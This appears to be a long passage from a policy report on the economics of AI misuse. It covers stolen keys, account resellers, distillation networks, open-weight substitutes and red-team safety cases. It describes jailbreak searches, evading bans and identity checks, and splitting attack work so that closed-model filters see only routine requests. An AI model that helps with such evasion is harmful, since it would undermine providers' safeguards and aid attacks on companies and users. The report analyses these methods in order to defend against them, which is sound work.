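The market has since become more specialized, so an attacker who wants to misuse a model no longer has to know how to steal a key. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, reports that some groups now break into companies while others run "LLM Mixers", services that combine stolen access from many sources and resell it. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* describes one group that collects AI credentials and sells them to other criminals.

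One reseller in Google's report offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month and left a single company with almost $1 million in charges. Because the reseller didn't pay for the tokens, it made money from its first few subscriptions instead of needing more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions to break even.

Other resellers exploit free credit. Kirk describes one that collected $100 introductory credits from Amazon's cloud service and had nearly 900 active users. If it sold each credit's tokens at 70% off, it would receive $30 per account, nearly all of it profit if an account cost ten cents. If an account cost $30, the reseller would only break even, and at 90% off it would lose $20 on each. Making accounts more expensive to replace could therefore put such a reseller out of business. It would do little against resellers that obtain startup credits, which reach $100,000 at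 Anthropic and $350,000 at Google, because an attacker can afford to set up a company to get that much credit.

Opening the accounts is largely automated. Over one month, Okta logged more than 105,000 attempts to sign up for free trials at an AI video company from only 251 internet addresses, or about 14 per address per day. A simple limit on sign-ups per address would have blocked many of them. More careful groups are harder to stop. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that one group linked to China tried to use a public program meant to get past CAPTCHAs and phone checks, open premium accounts and immediately cancel them. Another pooled accounts at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI so that losing any one of them mattered less.

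Some criminal AI tools are resold access to commercial models. Cloud Wars summarizes Google's finding that Xanthorox, which its sellers advertised as a private, self-hosted AI for crime, actually relied on commercial products, including Gemini. Providers can disrupt such a tool by finding and closing the accounts it uses.

### What buyers actually get

Buyers can't be sure that they are getting the model they paid for. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial resellers ("shadow APIs"), found that many of the services it checked substituted one model for another. One reseller's "GPT-5" appeared to be GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open-weight model. Some resellers also charged more than the official price. One charged about seven times as much for a Gemini model, and another charged 9% more for GPT-4o mini while apparently supplying a different model.

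A spammer may not care which model writes the messages, but someone who needs help with a difficult attack may get wrong answers from a weaker model and not notice. The audit advises researchers to run at least three separate test sessions and to distrust a service whose accuracy varies by more than 5%. An attacker can run the same tests, but has to pay for them and know the right answers. The reseller can also read everything the attacker sends, which gives it material for blackmail.

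Many buyers of resold access are honest. *Real Money, Fake Models* argues that simply forbidding academics to use unofficial resellers won't work, because regional restrictions and high prices leave some of them without a practical alternative. Shutting down a reseller therefore affects these people as well as criminals.

### The Claude account networks

The largest account networks that Anthropic has described were used to copy its models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of doing this without permission. It attributes more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax, made through a total of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

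Anthropic did not offer Claude commercially in China, so the companies used proxy services that resell access. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

Anthropic says it identified the three companies from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. Its post includes no reply from the three. Anthropic acknowledges that distillation is widely used and often legitimate, but it objects to the false accounts, the breach of its terms, and the danger that copied abilities will spread in models without its safeguards.

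The 16 million exchanges were spread over 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 per account. If accounts typically lasted that long, buying them at ten cents each would have added 0.015 cents to the cost of an exchange, and buying them at $30 each would have added 4.5 cents. All 24,000 accounts would have cost $2,400 at the lower price or $720,000 at the higher one. Even the larger sum might not deter a company developing a competing model.

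The average number of exchanges per account is a poor estimate of account lifetime. An operator who spreads traffic over 20,000 accounts gets few exchanges from each, even if the provider never bans any. Some accounts may still have been active when Anthropic counted, and those that also carried other customers' requests handled more than were counted. Use was also uneven. Anthropic says Moonshot had hundreds of accounts. If there were fewer than 1,000, they averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each, and the other companies' accounts averaged fewer than 600. Readers could calculate account lifetime only if Anthropic published how many requests each account made before its ban.

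The figure is an even weaker guide to how long a jailbreaker's account would last. Copying a model takes huge numbers of requests that mostly look harmless one at a time, so the provider has to recognize the pattern across accounts. Google has seen campaigns to copy its models that used more than 100 million prompts, which would take about 150,000 accounts at 670 prompts each. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, write that the number of queries a copier can send is limited by money, quotas and rate limits, and by skill at getting around them. A jailbreak search sends fewer requests, but they are more likely to trigger filters. Someone who already has a working jailbreak and needs 300 answers could get them from a single account. The Claude case does show that resellers can supply thousands of working accounts at once, and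 a jailbreaker can buy from them too.

### Protecting keys

The quickest remedy for a leaked key is to revoke it automatically. A provider or code-hosting site can scan public code for anything that looks like a key, and the provider can then disable it. The thief has to find or buy another. At 500,000 calls in eight hours, a key that lasts five minutes allows about 5,200 calls, so the same campaign would take 96 keys instead of one. GBHackers (2025), among others, recommends automatically replacing exposed keys, but public measurements of how much this reduces AI misuse are hard to find.

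Scanning misses keys that malware copies from a private computer. Short-lived keys help there, but customers in Anthropic's Defense Access program can have keys that last up to seven days, which is a long time when a thief can spend $100,000 a day. Revoking one key also doesn't stop a thief who controls the cloud account that creates them. One attacker in Google's report repeatedly created and deleted short-lived service accounts while watching the victim's bill.

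A default spending cap limits the loss when nobody notices the theft. With a cap of $500 per key, a reseller would need 2,000 stolen keys to obtain $1 million worth of tokens. At $10 each, the keys would cost $20,000, only 2% of the official price of the tokens. At $100 each, they would cost $200,000, and reselling the tokens at a 90% discount would lose money. Caps therefore deter resellers only if keys are also expensive. Like the monthly spending limits discussed earlier, they do little against low-volume misuse.

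Google and Okta recommend caps, though neither has published a before-and-after comparison. The case for caps is strongest for accounts that have never used AI, where the default could be zero. A thief would then need permission to raise the cap, and the provider could require the owner to approve the change with a physical security key. An honest company that suddenly gains many customers could lose service when it reaches the cap, so it needs advance warning and a quick way to raise the cap.

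Providers can also make a key useless outside its owner's systems. A customer can restrict it to certain internet addresses, and a provider can tie a session token to a secret stored in one device's security chip. An attacker who copies the key or token must also control a computer on the victim's network, or that device. This costs more than buying a stolen key or token and leaves more traces. Address restrictions would be difficult for developers whose programs run on changing cloud addresses, and people who work while traveling might get locked out.

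The evidence on binding is indirect. Okta has not seen passkeys, which tie a login to a device or a protected account, in any fraudulent sign-up campaign it tracks. Criminals may avoid them because passkeys are hard to produce in bulk, or because most services still offer an easier way to sign up. A passkey also doesn't protect a session token that malware steals after login, unless the provider binds that token too.

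### Cloud platforms, resellers and shared signals

An attacker will choose the cheapest route to a model. If an account costs $30 to replace on the developer's own service but ten cents on a cloud platform that offers the same model, the attacker only has to pay ten cents. Applying the same checks everywhere would raise that to $30. The Claude networks spread their traffic across Anthropic's API and outside cloud platforms, and Moonshot used several kinds of access, which made its accounts harder to connect to each other. These cases show that attackers use alternative routes, but nobody appears to have measured what happens when a provider makes the checks equal. Equal sign-up checks would also not have stopped Storm-2139, which used the credentials of approved customers.

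Resellers could be required to identify their customers, keep records and label each user's requests with a safety identifier like the one OpenAI uses. An attacker would then have to buy a false identity or use an illegal reseller, which might supply a different model from the one the attacker paid for. Microsoft already forbids customers from renting out its services without its permission. Its code of conduct requires companies that build applications on its models to take measures against fraudulent users at sign-up and afterward.

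These duties only work if someone enforces them, because a dishonest reseller can invent customers. A provider could buy access from its resellers under a false name to see whether they check. It could also suspend resellers with an unusually high share of flagged requests. Public evidence that such duties reduce misuse is lacking. They would mainly affect legitimate resellers, because the illegal ones already break the rules.

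Providers can act against illegal resellers more directly by sharing what they know about them. An attacker can use one payment card to open accounts at several companies. If a ban at one company leads the others to ban the attacker too, the attacker loses every account and needs a new card. Google Threat Intelligence Group suggests looking for network data connected with services that combine many accounts. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud platforms and authorities, and says partners' observations helped it identify who was behind some of the copying. This is evidence that sharing helps detection, but not yet that it raises the price of resold access.

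Sharing bans between companies also spreads mistakes. If one company wrongly bans a customer, that customer could lose access to every major model the same day, and winning an appeal there would not automatically restore the other accounts. Companies could reduce this risk by treating another provider's ban as a reason to look more closely, and by telling the other providers whenever they reverse a ban of their own.

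## Open-weight models as a substitute

An attacker who finds one model too expensive can use another. Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it on their own or rented computers, and no provider can ban them from using it. The cost of setting up and running such a model limits how much providers can raise an attacker's costs through prices, bans and identity checks before the attacker switches.

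### The ceiling

Suppose a project is worth G to the attacker if it succeeds. The hosted model succeeds with probability p, while the best substitute succeeds with probability p′ and costs C′ in total. The attacker will use the hosted model only if everything it costs, including the jailbreak search, tokens, replacement accounts and any expected penalty, comes to less than

C′ + (p − p′)·G.

The first part is what the attacker saves by not using the substitute, and the second is the value of the capability gap. If the substitute isn't worth using, the limit is p·G, the attacker's expected gain from the hosted model.

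For some tasks, open-weight models work as well as closed ones. Writing a million phishing messages on GPT-6 Luna costs about $170. Suppose an open-weight model writes them equally well on rented hardware for $200. Defenses on GPT-6 Luna can then raise the attacker's costs by at most $30. For example, requiring accounts that cost $30 each and last for 500 requests would add $60,000 to the cost of a campaign that brings in $10,000, but the attacker would switch to the open-weight model and lose only $30 in profit.

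The provider can impose higher costs on attackers when its model outperforms the open-weight alternative. Suppose a hosted model finds a software flaw worth $10,000 in half of its attempts, while an open-weight model finds one in a quarter of its attempts, at $1,000 each. An attacker with only one attempt would pay up to $3,500 to use the hosted model, which is the $1,000 saved plus $2,500 for the 25-point higher chance of success. An attacker who can keep trying would pay less. The open-weight model needs four attempts per flaw on average, which cost $4,000. The hosted model needs two, so the attacker would pay at most $2,000 for each. If the tokens for an attempt cost $500, the provider can add up to $1,500 before the attacker switches. A $14,200 jailbreak search would therefore drive away anyone who planned fewer than ten attempts.

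The example's assumption that the substitute succeeds half as often is close to one real comparison. ExploitBench tests whether models can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on it, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview. These scores include credit for partial progress, which is of little use to an attacker who needs a finished exploit. On the hardest step, taking full control of the target program, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the open-weight Kimi K3 succeeded on none of 41 tasks and the strongest models on 20. If the substitute never succeeds, retrying doesn't help, and the ceiling in the example rises to $5,000 per attempt.

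### The gap in months

Researchers usually express the gap between open-weight and closed models as the time since a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that it matched a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

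Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimates for both general ability and cyber skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only cyber skills. CAISI (2026) also evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model. The table shows these results together.

| Source and date | Open-weight model | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 |
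| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available since January | General | 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 |
| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 |

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software bugs to fix, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and GPT-5.5 81.0%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, they scored 41.7% and 78.0%. The public problems may have been in the models' training data, so the private test is probably the better guide to how they perform on new tasks.

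These comparisons can also overstate what an attacker gains from the best closed models. Claude Mythos Preview was never on general sale, and CAISI tested the closed models' capabilities with their filters switched off, which an ordinary customer can't do. For an attacker without special access, p in the formula is the chance that the hosted model succeeds with its safeguards on.

### Running a model without a provider

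GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte per parameter, it needs about 320 GB of memory, ten times what a top consumer graphics card has. TechInformed puts Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters. Someone who wants to run such models privately will usually have to rent data-center chips. At an illustrative $3 per chip per hour, an eight-chip server costs $24 an hour, so $1,000 buys about 42 hours.

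Smaller open-weight models can run on one consumer graphics card. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best of these trailed the leading models by a year or less. That estimate is more than a year old, but if it still holds, a gaming PC can now do roughly what the strongest models could do in late 2025, for little more than the price of electricity.

Open-weight models are also cheap to use through a hosting company. AISI compared the cost, at the developers' own prices, of using 100 million tokens to attack a simulated company network. It was about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Someone who uses a developer's service still has an account that the developer can monitor. Running a model on private servers avoids this, but the hardware cost per token is ten times as high at 10% use as at full use.

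Safeguards offer little protection once someone has the weights, because filters, monitoring and bans depend on control over access. AISI also warns that users can often easily reverse a model's refusal training. Even without modification, GLM-5.2 attempted all ten exploit-building tasks that CAISI gave it, although it refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of its successor, GLM-5.3, in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but never worked on Claude models with safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor, but the government results also suggest that the GLM models' safeguards are weak.

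An open-weight model therefore removes almost all of an attacker's search cost and the whole cost of replacing accounts, leaving only the costs of computing and labor. Nobody can patch copies that people have already downloaded, so the attacker can reuse the same modified model indefinitely.

### Cyber, biology and persuasion

In cybersecurity, the gap matters most for long and difficult attacks. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the strongest American models completed 28.5. But Kimi K3 did complete the whole attack in one of ten attempts. That rate may be enough for an attacker who can choose among hundreds of poorly protected companies. UK AISI and CAISI caution that the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real network would often be harder to attack.

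There is no comparable estimate for biology, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other fields. The gap on general science tests is small. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on graduate-level questions, compared with 92.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, and 74.5% on a harder test of scientific reasoning, compared with 83.0%. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did, though CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

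For published biological knowledge, the best closed model may add little, and the difficulty of finding a jailbreak for it may only send an attacker elsewhere. It could add more in a long laboratory project, where the user needs help working out why an experiment failed. A person who wants to cause mass harm has no revenue to use as G, but faces the same comparison. They will accept the trouble and risk of using a closed model only to the extent that it improves their chances.

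For mass persuasion, small open-weight models may already match leading closed ones. In experiments with almost 77,000 people, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, found that training a model to persuade mattered more than its size. With such training, a small open-weight model that runs on one consumer graphics card was about as persuasive as GPT-4o. Safeguards on closed models therefore can't raise the cost of this kind of misuse much above the cost of the hardware.

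A propagandist still needs social network accounts to reach people, however, and an open-weight model doesn't supply them. Phone checks and bans raise the cost of using those accounts, whichever model writes the messages. Spam filters do the same for phishing. The companies that deliver messages can therefore make high-volume misuse more expensive even when attackers use a downloaded model.

### Hosted models with weaker safeguards

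In the formula, the best substitute for Claude Fable 5 may be another hosted model with weaker safeguards, which an attacker can use without downloading anything. If a universal jailbreak for that model costs a few hundred dollars, raising the cost of one for Claude Fable 5 from $14,200 to $100,000 makes no difference to an attacker for whom either model is good enough.

The provider with the weakest safeguards therefore has the most influence over the total. Timm and colleagues propose a minimum standard under which every leading model would resist known and easily discovered jailbreaks, using defenses that other developers have already described and deployed. If every provider met it, the ceiling would rise to the cost of the next best option, which for many tasks would be an open-weight model. The increase could be large for tasks where open-weight models are much less capable.

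### What chip cards did to card fraud

Payment card fraud shows what happens when one route gets harder and others stay open. Britain began introducing chip and PIN cards in 2003 and made the PIN standard in shops in 2006. A chip is much harder to copy than a magnetic stripe, and a thief who steals the card also needs the PIN. Neither the chip nor the PIN protects purchases made online or by phone with just the card number. The losses below, in millions of pounds, are annual figures from the British card industry's trade bodies, APACS and later Financial Fraud Action UK.

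| Type of fraud | 2004 | 2008 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, phone and mail purchases | 151 | 328 | 221 |
| Counterfeit cards | 130 | 170 | 36 |
| Lost or stolen cards | 114 | 54 | 50 |
| Cards stolen in the mail | 73 | 10 | 11 |
| Identity theft | 37 | 47 | 23 |
| Total | 505 | 610 | 341 |

Between 2004 and 2008, losses from lost, stolen and intercepted cards fell by about £123 million, while losses from remote purchases rose by £177 million. Counterfeiting rose too, because criminals could still copy the magnetic stripe and use the copy in countries without chip readers. Losses abroad on British cards rose from about £93 million to £230 million. Total losses grew by 21%, although someone looking only at British shops would have seen a great success.

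Criminals switching from in-person to remote card fraud may not account for the whole rise in remote fraud. Online shopping grew quickly in those years, so remote fraud would have risen even without chip cards. By 2011, total card fraud was 32% below its 2004 level, after more countries had adopted chips and banks had added checks to online payments. Chips probably helped reduce fraud in the long run, but this took years and depended on others closing the remaining routes. AI companies can likewise add checks to hosted models over time, but they can't add them to open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

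### Which models attackers chose

In October 2026, CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) described a campaign that stole data from South Korean financial firms. Avis (2026), in *Papers at the Front Door*, reports that the campaign took data on about 68,000 people from seven firms. The attacker had left folders open on the internet, so investigators could see which tools one person had used with models from several companies.

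The attacker combined ARTEX, a free Chinese program for testing network security, with several language models. They used DeepSeek v4.1-flash for most of the work, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). They supplemented it with GLM-5.3 and xAI's closed Grok 4.6, which they ran through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. They also asked Claude where to sell stolen Korean data.

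The attacker seems to have shopped around, mostly using a cheap model and bringing in the strongest open-weight model for hacking only to supplement it. FAR.AI did not test Grok 4.6, but it had found jailbreaks most cheaply on that model's predecessor. Attacking these banks may not have required more capable tools. In *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (Moon, 2026), CrowdStrike partly blamed weak security.

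Attackers elsewhere have also combined open and closed products. Deepwatch describes suspected Chinese state-sponsored hackers who broke into systems in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan, using DeepSeek V4 Pro to plan and Claude Code to carry out commands. An attacker who divides the work this way can keep the requests most likely to trigger filters on the open model and send the closed provider only routine commands, so the provider's filters add little to the attacker's costs. Genians, a South Korean security company, found signs that the North Korean group Kimsuky had experimented with running models on its own machines.

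Reports from AI companies give a different impression because each company mainly sees its own customers. Google's 2026 threat reports, for instance, cover the stolen and pooled accounts described earlier. An attacker who runs a model on their own computer appears in no company's records unless they make a mistake, as the one in South Korea did. The share of attackers who use open-weight models is therefore unknown, and published cases probably understate it.

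Attackers have several reasons to keep using closed models. The best closed models succeed more often at hard tasks, and products such as Claude Code work without any setup. Running a large open-weight model takes expensive hardware and some skill, while resold access to a closed model can cost a tenth of the official price. Many attackers may also not expect to be punished. Saxe nevertheless argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that open models criminals can run privately matter more than the most powerful restricted ones. Criminals could use them at many stages of an attack with no provider watching.

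Attackers pay for closed models or steal access to them, which shows that they value these models more than open-weight ones, but not how much more they would pay. An attacker who chooses a closed model when it costs five dollars more than an open-weight one may switch when the difference reaches fifty.

### What a delay is worth

One objection to raising costs on closed models is that it may be futile if open-weight models match any closed model within months. Attackers would only have to wait, while honest customers would put up with bans and identity checks indefinitely. This objection is largely right for phishing and propaganda, because open-weight models can already write good enough messages. For those tasks, it doesn't matter if the best open-weight models stay six months behind the best closed ones.

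Cyberattacks are different because the targets change. Defenders fix the flaws that today's models can find, so attackers may need a newer model next year. As long as that continues, a six-month gap between open-weight and closed models is a lasting disadvantage for attackers who rely on open-weight models. AISI stresses that the gap also gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to prepare.

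The main example is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which in April 2026 gave selected organizations, but not the public, access to Claude Mythos Preview. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that Fasano and colleagues consider similarly strong at building exploits, followed in August, so defenders had a head start of more than four months. The number of flaws they had fixed on users' computers by then matters more than the number they had found.

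If owners of vulnerable systems update half of the remaining ones each month, 71% are still vulnerable after two weeks, 6% after four months, and under 2% after six months. A delay of months therefore protects far more systems than a delay of weeks, provided that people install the updates. Some never do, and the slowest may include hospitals and small firms that are least able to withstand an attack.

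Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because it shows where the flaw was. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 study security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model built working attacks on six recent releases, for about $1,000 in computing each. Loading a malicious page was enough to let an attacker read files on the victim's computer. Defenders who use their head start to publish thousands of fixes also have to deliver each one quickly.

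Supporters of open models dispute that delay favors defenders. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, argued that smaller security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools too. The model-sharing company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos replies that a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital cannot do.

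Both arguments have merit, and which is stronger depends on who uses the time. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026 as the point when AI's cyber risks began to materialize. The wave strained the people who respond to attacks, but Lambert also sees their work as a sign that the system is functioning. The disclosures and the number of flaws found don't show how much harm a longer delay would have prevented.

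A six-month delay helps defenders less in biology than in software, which they can update quickly. Vaccines, air filtration and better screening of DNA orders take years to put in place. The delay still postpones the time when more people could attempt an attack, but it will reduce risk permanently only if someone uses it to build those defenses.

### Raising the cost of open models

A developer can delay releasing the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments and delayed the public release by two weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, continue to require registration for their most capable cyber models. In the example above, a two-week delay protects 29% of vulnerable systems and a four-month delay protects 94%. Z.ai would lose customers if it waited longer,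 and a competitor could release an equally strong model in the meantime.

Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this for biology in *Deep Ignorance*. Their filtered models withstood over ten times as much hostile retraining as models with safeguards added after training, and showed no loss of other abilities. An attacker would have to find the missing knowledge and teach it to the model, which raises C′ in the formula. But a filtered model can still use the missing information if someone supplies it in the prompt. Filtering would also be much harder in cybersecurity, because finding a flaw to fix it takes nearly the same knowledge as finding one to exploit it.

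Moonshot's license for Kimi K3 requires businesses above a certain size that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to TechInformed. Moonshot could use these agreements to make hosts monitor customers and ban abusers. Attackers who don't want to run a server would then again have to get accounts and replace banned ones. But criminals will not obey a license, and internal use needs no agreement.

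Companies that rent out chips could check their customers' identities, as the US government proposed in 2024. But misuse takes little hardware. A rule aimed at training large models might apply to customers who rent thousands of chips for weeks, while each Firefox exploit took about $1,000 worth of computing. To catch misuse on that scale, rental companies would have to check nearly everyone who rents a single server. They also normally can't see what customers ask the model, so they would have no flagged requests to link to a customer's identity.

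Identity checks could still help after an attack. CrowdStrike found a server in Hong Kong used by the person who attacked South Korean banks, but the attacker's identity remains unconfirmed. Avis argues that an identity register for AI users would have added nothing, because the attacker had left so many files in the open. But those files gave the police only clues, and a verified rental record might have given them a name. An attacker who used stolen cloud credentials or their own graphics card would leave no such record.

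A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, also concerns rented chips, but it aims to slow down Chinese developers, who had been using data centers abroad to work with Nvidia chips they could not import. The rule requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It does not make rental companies look for individual abusers.

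It could still affect those abusers indirectly, because several of the best open-weight models are Chinese. The Business Times (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. A longer wait for Moonshot's next Kimi model would widen the capability gap and raise the ceiling for hosted models, but it would also affect security teams that depend on open-weight models.

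## Testing whether the measures deter misuse

Most estimates of attackers' costs so far depend on assumed account prices, account lifetimes and detection rates. A provider can measure some of these before releasing a model by paying people to attack the model. It can measure others only after release, by introducing a check for some customers first and watching what abusers do.

### Paying people to attack the safeguards

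In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues describe how to run the tests before release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In their example, a hypothetical developer must show that its AI assistant adds less than a fixed amount of expected harm. The procedure follows the five steps in UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*.

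The attacker in this case is a novice with little experience in the field and a budget of less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks on an attack. The developer trains its model to refuse, filters inputs and outputs, checks identities, bans repeat offenders and reports the worst of them to the police. Every 24 hours, it retrains both the model and the filters to block newly discovered jailbreaks.

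Experts write a set of harmful requests that covers the stages of an attack. A red team tries to get the model to answer them, in any order and with any wording. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the same model would give without safeguards. For each red-teamer, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent getting around the safeguards. Someone who gets nothing for 15 days and then 90 answers in an afternoon has probably found a universal jailbreak. A slow, steady rise suggests that each request needs its own jailbreak.

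The results are a cautious estimate only if the red-teamers are more skilled than the novices and try just as hard. The developer therefore pays contractors a bonus for success, drops those who do much worse than their colleagues, and hires nobody who owns shares in the company. Red-teamers may use whatever a novice could, including other AI models, online forums and a cash budget.

If the developer patched only once a day, a red-teamer with a new jailbreak could get through the whole set of requests before the next patch. A real attacker has other work to do between questions and may benefit from no more than three answers a day. In the example, the developer therefore patches every 24 hours or after three fulfilled requests, whichever comes first.

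### The ban evaluation

In the main evaluation, the developer leaves its red-teamers' accounts open, because repeated bans would give them less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results erratic. Instead, it tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty to their score.

In the ban evaluation, a second red team measures the time penalty for each ban by trying to get back in past the KYC checks. The team can't legally use stolen identities, so experts estimate how much time illegal methods would save. Suppose a red-teamer spends 12 days on jailbreaks and would have been banned 16 times. If the second team needs half a day to replace an account, the bans add eight days, for a total of 20.

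Clymer and colleagues say a developer needs to run the ban evaluation only once for a given set of KYC measures. That seems optimistic, since sellers of Google accounts found new sources of phone numbers within three months of a crackdown. The team should also try buying accounts, because 16 accounts at $30 each would cost a novice $480 and perhaps save most of the eight days. Measuring the penalty in days also leaves out any deterrent effect from the fear of prosecution.

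### Buying jailbreaks

A novice can buy a jailbreak instead of searching for one. The developer in the safety case therefore rewards people who report jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls below what a novice might conceivably spend. If that limit were $30,000, the developer would buy and patch a jailbreak on sale for $5,000 but could ignore one on sale for $50,000. Novices could then use a jailbreak they can afford only until the developer found and patched it.

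The plan has three weaknesses. A seller can supply ten novices before the developer learns that the jailbreak is for sale, and then sell it to the developer as well. A standing offer to buy jailbreaks also gives people a reason to search for more, and the money may go to criminals. A public bounty avoids paying criminals, and the other two problems matter less if the developer patches quickly.

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak in an early program. It raised the maximum to $25,000 in 2025, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes a newer version of Anthropic's filters, puts the maximum at $35,000, plus a 5% bonus for each additional answer that is detailed enough. That maximum is more than the novice in the safety case could pay. By May 2025, the bounty had turned up one universal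 jailbreak, for which Anthropic paid $25,000 before patching it, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

These rewards don't measure the full cost of a search. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a public challenge in which 339 people held more than 300,000 chats with a protected model. Four teams shared $55,000, and only one of them passed all eight levels with a single universal jailbreak. The payout averaged about $162 per participant, or 18 cents per chat, but most participants earned nothing. A criminal who hired the same number of searchers would have to pay the unsuccessful ones too.

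Bounty programs can also remove the expense and effort that pricing and account checks are meant to add. For the newer filters, Anthropic gave testers access that used no credits, partly to spare them inconvenience. The test therefore measured how hard the filters were to break for someone who paid nothing per request.

### Turning delay into risk

A delay of 20 days matters only if it makes people give up. The safety case estimates this with an uplift model, which calculates how much expected damage an AI assistant adds:

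U = R_post − R_none

R_none = a · D · ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

R_post = a · D · ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

R_none is the expected annual damage without the assistant, R_post is the expected annual damage with the assistant and its safeguards, and U is the difference. (The paper prints p_pre in the equation for R_none, but its own definitions require p_none.)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts per year |
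| D | Average damage from a successful attempt |
| t | Time an attacker invests, here in days |
| f(t) | Distribution of that time across attackers |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after t days without the assistant |
| p_pre(t) | The same chance with an assistant that has no safeguards |
| p_post(t) | The same chance with safeguards |
| r | Number of harmful requests fulfilled |
| Q | Requests per day that an attacker would make without safeguards |
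| E(r) | Total days spent evading safeguards to fulfill r requests |

The results of the red-team tests enter through one rule:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

An attacker who has r answers is as close to success as they would be with r answers and no safeguards, but took E(r) days longer to get there.

Suppose an attack takes 100 requests and an attacker makes ten a day. Without safeguards this takes ten days. If evasion adds 20, it takes 30. Half of all attackers are willing to invest ten days, but only 15% are willing to invest 30. To keep the integral simple, assume that nobody can succeed before the hundredth answer and that 20% succeed after it. (This ignores the paper's two-week minimum for an attempt.)

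With ten attempts a year and $50 million in damage per success, the expected damage without safeguards is 10 × 50% × 20% × $50 million, or $50 million a year. With safeguards it is $15 million. If 5% of attackers would persist long enough without the assistant to have the same 20% chance of success, R_none is $5 million. The assistant therefore adds $45 million a year in expected damage without safeguards and $10 million with them.

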